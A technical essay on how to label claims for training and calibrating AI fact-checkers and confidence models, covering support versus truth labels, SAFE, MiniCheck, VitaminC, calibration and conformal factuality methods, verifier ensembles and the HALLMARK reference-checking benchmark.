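Whichever model a developer picks, training it takes a thousand or more claims that someone has marked right or wrong. Researchers often use exam or trivia questions because these come with answer keys. People also ask about things that have no key, such as the history of a little-known bridge, and they need a score most for those answers. Someone then has to check each claim individually. *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a small model that checks claims against documents, reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

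### Support labels and truth labels

A support checker learns from support labels, which record whether a particular passage backs a claim. The labeller only has to read the passage and the claim. A confidence model never sees a passage, so it needs truth labels, which record whether the claim is right. These take much longer to produce because the labeller must find the evidence and decide how far to trust it.

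C3, the claim that the bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day, could receive any of these labels:

| Labeller | Evidence | Label for C3 |
|---|---|---|
| A lenient reader | The 1998 survey | Supported |
| A strict reader | The 1998 survey | Not enough information about today |
| Any reader | The highway authority's latest count of 28,000 | Contradicted |
| A program that compares answers | An answer key that gives 40,000 | Right |
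| An expert | Everything available | Wrong |

A confidence model trained on support labels will learn to predict whether a search finds a page that agrees with the claim. It would score C3 too high, because several travel websites repeat the old figure.

A true claim can also be labeled unsupported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated biography of Lanny Flaherty which stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore's method marks this as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the film's page does. The label is correct for Flaherty's page but would be wrong as a label for whether the claim is true.

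### People, answer keys and grading models

Experts give the most trustworthy labels, but they are slow and expensive, so expert datasets tend to be small. SciFact, a well-known dataset, has 1,409 scientific claims. Careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators check 786 facts from biographies, using anything on the internet. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used the majority vote as the label.

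The cheapest way to label an answer is to have software check whether it contains the reference answer. This check can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently, as with "NYC" and "New York City", and it can pass a long answer that contains the right words among several wrong ones. A language model that sees the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer can allow for differences in wording. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, graded one model's answers in five subjects themselves and calculated how many percentage points the model's accuracy under each method differed from its accuracy under their own grading.

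| Subject | GPT-4 with the reference answer | GPT-3.5 with the reference answer | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 came closest on average but was far off in philosophy, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than text matching in anatomy and mathematics. These figures also understate the number of bad labels, because opposite errors cancel out. If a grader marks ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the measured accuracy doesn't change. Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label their training data because it was faster and cheaper.

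### SAFE

All of these automatic methods need a reference answer. For open questions, a developer can use a search engine instead. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. Its splitting stage is one of those that Metropolitansky and Larson compared with Claimify. The whole system works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
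2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads the results, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 facts. According to DailyAI, the system ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and agreed with 72% of the human labels. The researchers then checked a small sample of the disagreements more thoroughly and judged SAFE correct in 76% of them. They also found that SAFE was 20 times cheaper than the raters, and described its performance as "superhuman". VentureBeat reported that this description was controversial. Hired raters are easier to outperform than professional fact-checkers.

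If that sample was typical, and SAFE and the raters were never both wrong about the same fact, SAFE mislabelled about 7% of the facts (0.28 × 0.24). An independent test on Zhao and colleagues' 786 facts was less favourable, with SAFE disagreeing with the majority of the annotators 15.5% of the time. Running one step at a time, SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per answer, so labelling 1,000 answers that way would cost $490 and take about 20 days.

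Zhao and colleagues attribute some of SAFE's errors to its search results, which are short extracts that often lack context. They found that repeated queries returned many duplicates, and that the extra text could distract the model. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that the relevance filter removes facts it should keep. Their alternative, BAFE, checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page doesn't support it. BAFE agreed with the annotators 89.3% of the time, and each answer cost $0.07 and took seven minutes to check. The comparison covers only biographies, which suit Wikipedia, and the researchers were testing their own system.

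*SAGE* (Badshah, 2026) describes a newer system that searches less rigidly. A model summarizes what it has found and uses the summary to refine its next query. The paper reports "substantial to perfect agreement" with human graders on several sets of questions. But with any search method, the labeller can only be as accurate as the pages it finds.

### How labelling errors pass into the second model

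A confidence model learns how often similar claims get the label "right", whether or not the labels are true. Suppose a labeller makes mistakes at random on a share *e* of claims. If a group of claims is right with probability *p*, the share with the label "right" is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

With *e* = 0.1, claims that are right 90% of the time get the label "right" 82% of the time, and claims that are right 10% of the time get it 18% of the time. The second model's scores move towards 50%, but their order stays the same. A developer who knows the error rate could correct for this shift.

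Consistent mistakes do more harm. If the labeller accepts every outdated figure that enough websites repeat, the second model will learn that such claims are right, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the error. A test set from the same labeller would hide the problem because it would contain the same mistakes.

*VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers biomedical questions from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A fine-tuned support checker compares each claim with the abstract it cites. On 122 claims with expert labels, GPT-4 found only 59% of the contradictions. The researchers then used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to label their system's own answers. Measured against those labels, the checker's F1 score for contradictions was between 0.12 and 0.24, compared with 0.82 on the expert labels. The drop may come partly from the checker's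 errors and partly from errors in the GPT labels, and the scores can't separate the two. A checker trained on GPT-4's labels would probably also learn to miss contradictions.

### Making wrong claims on purpose

A good generator makes few mistakes, so its answers supply few wrong claims for training. Many researchers therefore create false claims themselves. These must be hard enough that the second model can't recognize them without reading the evidence. In FEVER, for instance, crowd workers worded true and false claims differently, so a model that never saw the evidence did surprisingly well.

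VitaminC, the dataset behind R2VC, avoids this by giving the same claim both labels. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. In one, an editor raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that sales were below five million, and the new one refutes it. The two passages are otherwise nearly identical, so the model has to find the detail that matters. For the bridge, a similar pair would give the opening year as 1932 in one passage and 1931 in the other.

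Building VitaminC took a lot of human work. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 35% involved a factual change. A group of 70 native English speakers then wrote and reviewed the claims, usually two per edit, one supported by each version of the sentence. This produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER, after annotators rewrote its evidence to reverse the verdicts. When the evidence changed, a model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases, and a model trained on both datasets did so in 86%.

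*MiniCheck* replaces most of that human work with GPT-4. One of its two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one of the sentences missing.
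5. GPT-4 checks whether the remaining information still supports the fact. If it doesn't, the new document becomes a negative example.

For C2, the two sentences might be "The county's chief engineer designed the bridge" and "Reyes was the county's chief engineer". Without the second sentence, the document no longer shows that Reyes designed the bridge. The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a section in one sentence, software removes the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports the summary.

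The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing NLI dataset, and trained a model with 770 million parameters. They tested it on ten datasets with human labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. The model scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the test of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The same base model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples scored only 61.4%, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

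A third approach is to adapt labels experts have already made. For *Verif.ai* (2024), an earlier version of the biomedical system, Košprdić and colleagues removed duplicate claims from SciFact. Where an example cited several papers but had no evidence in any of them, they split it into one example per paper. For the 2026 version, they also combined the sentence labels into one label per abstract, because their generator cites whole abstracts. This left 1,213 pairs. The resulting checker had an F1 of 0.88 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4 without any examples. But Ljajić, Košprdić and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific QA System with Verifiable Answers*, found that it handled small differences in numbers poorly. VitaminC's near-identical passages might help.

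### What artificial errors miss

Artificial errors reflect the method used to produce them. VitaminC's real edits mostly concern facts that change often or attract corrections, such as quantities. Many of *MiniCheck*'s negatives are documents from which something is missing, and a checker learns little from them about documents that contradict a claim. Both kinds are labeled "unsupported" in its training data.

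A generator's own mistakes tend to be plausible. It might name Reyes as the bridge's designer because Reyes designed the approach roads, or merge two documents into a statement that neither contains, as often happened in AI-Q's notes. Real errors like these are hard to collect. According to *MiniCheck*, most existing collections are so small that researchers reserve them for testing.

*MiniCheck*'s model, which was trained on artificial data, had a balanced accuracy of only 59.0% on answers to questions written by experts in their own fields, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored about the same, at 59.2%, so the artificial training data can't be the only reason for the low score. A developer who wants a checker for specialist questions can't assume that one that works on easier material will also work on those.

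### How many labels are enough

A confidence model can be trained with fairly few labels. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to do better than prompting the model for a score or comparing several samples. More data kept helping, up to the full 20,000, but each extra example helped less after about 5,000.

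With those labels, the scores were about as good in social science as in other subjects, even though the training set contained almost no social science. One reason may be that the model learns in part which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. When the researchers kept the labels but replaced the answers with incorrect ones, a model trained on the altered data still did fairly well, though clearly worse than one that saw the real answers.

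I would treat 1,000 labels as a minimum, since each one covered a whole answer to a question with a known solution. Later work hasn't settled how many are needed for separate claims in long answers. For instance, Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 graded responses per generator, but these were answers to exam questions. Košprdić and colleagues found that training on 90% of SciFact instead of 80%, a difference of about 120 pairs, raised F1 on a different medical dataset from 0.44 to 0.48. That is one comparison between two training runs, but it suggests that a small dataset is worth enlarging.

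### When wrong claims are rare

The total number of labels matters less if nearly all of them are the same. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were right, and 90.5% in its 500-word ones. To collect 1,000 wrong claims at those rates, a developer would have to label about 18,000 claims from the short biographies or 10,500 from the long ones. Longer answers contain more errors mainly because the generator runs out of facts it can reliably recall.

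Class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others, can make a useless model look adequate. About 22% of the SciFact examples are contradictions. In one of Košprdić and colleagues' training runs, a model correctly identified none of the contradictions in the test set but still had an accuracy of 61%.

When most claims are right, the agreement rate can also make labellers look more reliable than they are. If 90% of claims are right, two people who each mark 90% of them "right" at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If two labellers mark the same share "right" and agree on 90% of claims, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

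When wrong claims are rare, developers often show the model more of them in training. This helps it recognize wrong claims but distorts its probabilities. Suppose half the claims in training are wrong but only 10% are wrong in use. A claim that scores 0.5 resembles the right and wrong training examples equally. But right claims are nine times as common as wrong ones in use, so the claim has a 0.9 probability of being right. The developer has to correct the scores for the real proportions before anyone sees them.

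### Labels go out of date

A new version of the generator makes different mistakes, so the old truth labels no longer show how often it is right, even if they are still correct. For example, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was far lower than its predecessor's, so a confidence model trained on the predecessor's answers could badly misjudge Astra's. Generalized Correctness Models transferred well to unfamiliar generators, but a developer would still need fresh labels to confirm this for a new generator. Training the generator to raise the score it gets from the second model also changes its mistakes, possibly in ways the second model can't detect.

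Labels also become less useful when users ask about subjects the labels don't cover. Košprdić and colleagues' checker had an F1 of 0.88 on SciFact but only 0.44 on claims about COVID-19, even though both sets of claims are medical. Kapoor and colleagues tested their confidence models on programming problems, which the training data didn't include. For all three generators, the trained models' scores ranked answers better than an untrained model's did, but calibration was slightly worse for two of them. The exact figures are unreliable because the test had only 62 problems and few correct solutions.

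Facts also change. If the bridge's traffic rises to 40,000 next year, C3 will become true and its old label will be wrong. A support label lasts longer because it records whether one fixed text supports another. The 1998 survey will always support the claim that the bridge carried 40,000 vehicles a day in 1998. However, web pages change, so the developer has to save the passage as well as its address.

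### A labelling procedure

A developer could put all this together as follows:

1. Take questions from real use and have the current generator answer them. Split the answers into claims, and save each claim with its original sentence, the date and the generator's version. Add artificial errors to the training data if wrong claims are scarce, but keep them out of the test data.
2. Divide the data by question before training. All four claims about the bridge should go into either the training set or the test set, along with any other answers to the same question. Košprdić and colleagues divided their pairs at random, so a claim with several cited papers could appear in both sets and make the test too easy.
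3. Have a model with a search engine label the training claims for truth. Save the passages it finds, and label support separately.
4. Have two people label a few hundred claims independently, including the whole test set, without seeing the model's labels. Their disagreements show which claims are ambiguous. Their agreed labels show how often the labelling model is wrong, and whether it keeps making the same mistake. With 300 claims, an estimated error rate of 10% has a margin of about three points either way.
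5. After each update to the generator, label a fresh sample of its answers and retrain the second model if its scores no longer fit. Recheck old claims that can change, such as C3. User corrections, which *Verif.ai* was designed to save for retraining, can add to the sample but can't replace it, because users correct only the mistakes they notice.

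## Calibrating the score and testing it

Labelled claims can also show what a score means. A support score of 0.8, for example, doesn't mean an 80% chance that the claim is true.

Softmax makes a checker's three label probabilities add up to 1, but that doesn't ensure that 80% of the passages scored 0.8 support their claims. Even if they do, a supported claim can be false. Suppose that 90% of supported claims are true, and so are 60% of unsupported ones, since searches often miss the right page. A claim with an 80% chance of support then has this chance of being true:

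0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

If the sources are worse and only 70% of supported claims are true, the chance that the claim is true falls to 0.68. A developer who wants to display that chance therefore has to calibrate the score against labels that record whether claims are true.

For the bridge answer, the support checker scored C1, C2 and C3 at 0.97, 0.20 and 0.55, and the confidence model scored C4 at 0.6. Suppose calibration against truth labels changes these scores to 0.95, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50. C2 rises because unsupported claims are often true, and C4 falls because the confidence model has scored similar claims too high.

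### Three ways to rescale a score

The usual methods learn a rule for converting raw scores into calibrated ones. They need labelled claims that the developer has not used to train the second model and will not use in the final test.

Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. Run the second model on the held-out claims.
2. Convert each score *s* into log-odds, *z* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below.
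3. Find the two numbers *a* and *b* that make *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*)) fit the labels best, with the same penalty as in training the confidence model.
4. Apply the same formula to new claims.

With *a* = 0.78 and *b* = 0.23, this formula turns 0.97, 0.20 and 0.55 into 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, the values for C1 to C3. The confidence model's scores need their own *a* and *b*, because a 0.6 from that model doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from the support checker.

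Temperature scaling fits only one number, *T*, and divides the log-odds by it. A *T* of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25, so it corrects a model whose scores are too close to 0 or 1. It leaves 0.5 unchanged. If claims scored 0.5 are right 60% of the time, changing *T* can't correct this, but logistic scaling can by adjusting *b*.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a claim being right never falls as its score rises. It sorts the held-out claims by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has the lower observed accuracy. Suppose there are 100 claims at each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, of which 25, 55, 45 and 90 are right. The group at 0.6 is less accurate than the group at 0.4, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.50. Isotonic regression can correct bends in the relationship between score and accuracy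 that the other two methods can't. However, with few labels it also fits chance variation, and merging discards any real difference between the merged groups.

None of these methods adds information. Temperature scaling, and logistic scaling with a positive *a*, keep the claims in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. A calibration rule can stop fitting when the subject changes. A small new sample may be enough to refit it, as with the general correctness model, which needed only 5% of TriviaQA.

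### Calibrating claims instead of answers

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested whether scoring claims separately gives better-calibrated numbers than scoring whole answers. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim then received a score that mixed two signals:

confidence = *α* × (share of sampled answers that contain the claim) + (1 − *α*) × (verification score)

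For open models, the verification score was the typical probability of the claim's words. For closed models, it came from a 14-level scale of how decisively the model stated the claim. The researchers tuned *α* on held-out data where they could, then applied temperature or Platt scaling to the claim scores.

They compared the method with seven baselines. Three were unscaled scores: the probability of the answer, that probability with step-by-step reasoning, and confidence stated in words. Two applied Platt or temperature scaling to the answer's probability. The other two were HalluMeasure, which labels separate claims using NLI, and LMvsLM, which has one model cross-examine another to expose contradictions. The table gives ECE for the four generators under all of these methods except the two that use step-by-step reasoning or stated confidence.

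| Questions and generator | Unscaled | Platt | Temperature | HalluMeasure | LMvsLM | Claim-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.242 | 0.288 | 0.200 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.270 | 0.123 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.126 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.171 | 0.006 |
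| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.363 | 0.154 | 0.989 | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B | 0.241 | 0.176 | 0.057 | 0.475 | 0.997 | 0.376 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.066 | 0.983 | 0.267 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 0.277 | 0.366 | 0.118 | 0.997 | 0.112 | 0.412 |

Temperature scaling of the whole answer's probability had a lower ECE than the claim-level method in seven of the eight rows. The exception was GPT-4o on TriviaQA, where the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006 and temperature scaling had 0.096. The claim-level scores there matched the average accuracy very closely, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765 for temperature scaling. Their Brier score was also worse (0.208 against 0.165).

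Abbasli and colleagues' own figures don't fit well with their explanation for the poor results on TruthfulQA, which is that models confidently state common misconceptions. For the claim-level method with GPT-4o, the error rate among the answers the system keeps, averaged over every possible cut-off, was only 0.002, even though the scores ranked answers worse than chance. That is likely only if the grading counted nearly every answer as right, in which case the ECE of 0.412 reflects too little confidence rather than too much.

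The results give little reason to expect that splitting an answer into claims will by itself improve calibration. The case for scoring claims separately is that a reader of the bridge answer who sees 0.95 for C1 and 0.30 for C2 knows to check C2, but couldn't tell that from a single score of 0.59.

### Confidence from a judge's written checks

When a support checker writes out its reasoning, the text may show whether to trust its verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, developed a way to measure this at the job site Indeed. A judge, which is a prompted language model, lists the claims in a text, checks each one against a document and gives an overall verdict. VERDI then computes three values from what the judge wrote:

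- Step-verdict alignment: the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict.
- Claim-level margin: the share of claims on the majority side, so 1 means that every claim got the same result.
- Evidence grounding: the share of the judge's quotations that software can find in the document, with longer quotations counting for more.

It adds four counts: all words, hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression then converts the resulting seven values into a probability that the verdict is right, without running the judge again.

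Suppose a judge finds that C1 and C3 have support and C2 doesn't, and rejects the bridge answer because one claim failed. Only one of its three conclusions agrees with "reject", so the alignment is 1/3, even though the verdict follows from the rule. The paper gives an example with the same pattern but counts the alignment as 2/3. Low alignment is a clearer warning when the judge assesses one claim at a time.

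Qi and colleagues compared VERDI with the probability that GPT-4.1-mini assigned to its answer word. That probability was above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of verdicts, which leaves almost no variation for a calibrator to use.

| Test | AUROC of the answer word's probability | AUROC of VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| FEVER (short factual claims) | 0.523 | 0.737 |
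| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.511 | 0.910 |

With three open Qwen models as judges, VERDI's AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.70. On six of Indeed's own checks with GPT-5.4-mini, its ECE ranged from 0.021 to 0.115. The worst ECE was on a check where the judge was right 99.6% of the time, so there were hardly any errors to learn from.

The simple counts account for much of the score's performance. On Indeed's data with GPT-4.1-mini, they reached an AUROC of 0.843 without the three main values, compared with 0.832 for all seven together. The regression transfers unevenly between datasets. When Qi and colleagues trained it on Indeed's data and tested it on SummEval, AUROC was 0.517, close to chance, but weights trained on FEVER reached 0.761 on Indeed's data.

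VERDI can't detect a judge's error when the steps in its reasoning are consistent with the wrong verdict. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. If the judge misreads "approach roads" as the whole bridge and then reasons correctly from that, every step will agree with the wrong verdict.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer can use many judges instead of examining one closely. The simplest way to combine their scores is a weighted average. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that tunes the weights using questions with known answers. *Weaver* (Saad‑Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) estimates each verifier's reliability mostly without known answers, from how often the verifiers agree.

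More than 30 reward models and language-model judges assessed answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Individually, they were right 43% to 62% of the time. When at least 20 agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly.

A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose verifiers A and B are right with probabilities *a* and *b*, whether the answer is right or wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

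2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

These accuracies determine how much weight each verifier's verdict gets. If A rejects an answer that B and C accept, and right and wrong answers are equally common, the odds that the answer is right are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or about 1.04. The answer therefore has a 51% probability of being right, even though two of the three verifiers accepted it.

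Weaver turns every verifier's output into a yes or no, using labels for 1% of the data to choose the cut-offs, and drops verifiers that output either one too often. It then estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, Weaver raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 42.9% for the first answer to 72.1% by choosing among up to 100 answers. A majority vote among the answers reached 45.5%. Saad‑Falcon and colleagues also trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation.

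These tests used mathematics, science and reasoning questions and did not measure whether sources support claims. The independence assumption may be harder to meet for factual claims, because many verifiers can learn the same wrong opening date from the same websites. Weaver would then count their agreement as evidence that the date is correct.

### One number for the whole answer

Readers may also want a score for the complete answer, and two different numbers could serve. The expected share of right claims is the average of the calibrated probabilities:

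(0.95 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.5875

This holds however the claims are related. The chance that all four are right does depend on that. If the claims are independent, it is the product:

0.95 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.0855

If the claims aren't independent, the chance that all four are right is between 0 and 0.30. It can't exceed the probability of the weakest claim, C2, and reaches 0.30 only if the other three are right whenever C2 is. It can be 0 because the four chances of being wrong add up to 1.65, and any total of at least 1 is enough for every case to contain a mistake. Real claims are seldom independent. For example, a single page about the wrong bridge could make all four wrong.

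The average is useful to someone who wants to know how much of the answer to believe, while someone who will copy the whole answer into a report is better served by the chance that every claim is right. The gap between the two measures widens as answers get longer. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the expected share of correct claims is 95%, but the chance that all 20 are correct is 36%.

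### Conformal factuality

A developer can also fix the acceptable chance of a mistake in advance and remove claims until the answer meets it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model. For a guarantee of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Collect a calibration set of, say, 99 answers. Split them into claims, score each claim and label it right or wrong.
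2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every wrong claim. This lies just above the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9, the 90th.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score at least that much.

If the 90th cut-off is 0.58, the bridge answer would keep C1 and C3 and lose C2 and C4. If the highway authority's count shows that C3 is false, the method has failed on this answer, which should happen at most 10% of the time.

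The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration answers and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new answer's safe cut-off is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and in those cases the chosen cut-off removes every wrong claim. In general, with *n* calibration answers and a tolerated failure rate *α*, the method takes cut-off number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The smallest failure rate it can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration answers.

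The proof holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores force the method to remove more claims. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee is of little use unless enough of the answer remains. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests with GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on questions from *FActScore*, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The method kept more than half of the claims.

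Exchangeability fails when users start asking about a new subject or the developer updates the generator. Even when it holds, the 90% is an average over all questions. If nine-tenths of the questions have a success rate of 93% and the other tenth only 63%, the average is still 90%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each subject, but needs enough calibration answers in each. The guarantee also covers only what the labels measure, so if the labellers accept outdated figures, answers that repeat those figures count as correct.

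### False alarms when mistakes are rare

A checker can look accurate in testing and still give mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 88% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It would flag 44 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
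| Total | 139 | 861 | 1,000 |

Only 44 of the 139 flags are right, or 32%. This share is the checker's precision. In general, if *d* is the share of bad claims it catches, *f* the share of good claims it flags and *r* the share of all claims that are bad:

precision = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If half the claims were unsupported, the same checker's precision would be 90%. When 5% are unsupported, its precision is 32%. Catching every unsupported claim would raise that only to 34%, but halving the false alarms would raise it to 48%. The checker is still useful at 32% precision, because fewer than 1% of the claims it leaves unflagged are unsupported.

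### HALLMARK

This arithmetic is central to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. An audit had found such references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. HALLMARK tests only whether a program can tell if a reference's details are right, not whether it can tell if the cited work supports a claim.

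The main collection has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real and 1,490 are fake or contain an error. The real ones come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the others by altering real records. They also added references invented by a language model, references they wrote themselves to fool particular checks, and 108 collected from real-world sources. They sorted the errors into 14 types, ranging from easy ones, such as a publication date in the future, to hard ones, such as a title with a word or two changed ("Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need").

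The table shows results on 1,119 of the references. The last column gives the precision formula's result when 2% of references are bad, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Verifier | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | ECE | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.297 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.052 | 10.7% |
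| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.041 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.190 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% | 0.279 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.316 | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 0.395 | 24.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many bad references as Sonnet 4.6, but if 2% of references were bad, about 38 of every 39 flags would be false alarms. The last row shows a rule-based program that the same researchers developed alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit and don't rank it.

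The weaker verifiers, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave nearly the same stated confidence whether their verdicts were right or wrong. Both had a median of 0.95 in each case, and their averages differed by less than 0.01 between the two. A developer could rescale 0.95 to the true accuracy, but could not use it to choose which flags a person should check.

Asking both models would help less than Weaver's independence assumption implies. Both models missed 30 of the same bad references. If their errors had been independent among real references and among bad ones, that number would have been about eight.

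Database searches helped verifiers catch more bad references, but the verifiers still flagged many good ones. When GPT-5.1 was allowed up to five searches, it caught 96.7% of the bad references but also flagged 47.8% of the good ones, because it tended to treat a paper's absence from one database as proof of fabrication. Kim and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple program that searched three databases. When the program flagged every reference missing from at least one database, it flagged 72.9% of the good ones. Flagging only references missing from all three reduced that to 4.9% but caught only 25.1% of the bad ones, since a real paper cited with the wrong venue still appears in every database.

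Their best results came from a two-stage system. Bibtex-updater checked the references first and passed those it couldn't settle, about a fifth, to a language model with search tools. With Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. By the same formula, if 2% of references were bad, its precision would be about 35%, though this too is an upper limit because of the shared design.

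GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. Results for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, but those models may have seen the papers in training. When GPT-5.1 was told its training cut-off and allowed to answer "uncertain", it raised no false alarms on the recent papers it still judged, but it answered "uncertain" on over half of the older papers too.

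The advice on deployment depends on how common bad references are, what a missed one costs and how much time reviewers have:

- For a conference with few bad references and limited reviewing time, choose a verifier with few false alarms.
- For authors checking a draft, or a pile of references that already look suspicious, choose one that catches more, because more of its flags will be right.
- Where a missed fabrication is very costly, or people will review every flag anyway, accept many false alarms in return for catching nearly everything.

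Kim and colleagues found that, without the extra instruction about training cut-offs, no verifier was reliable for papers from the past 12 months. They also recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, since flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author. If a real paper cited with a wrong detail doesn't count as a bad reference, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the two-stage system.

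### A test procedure

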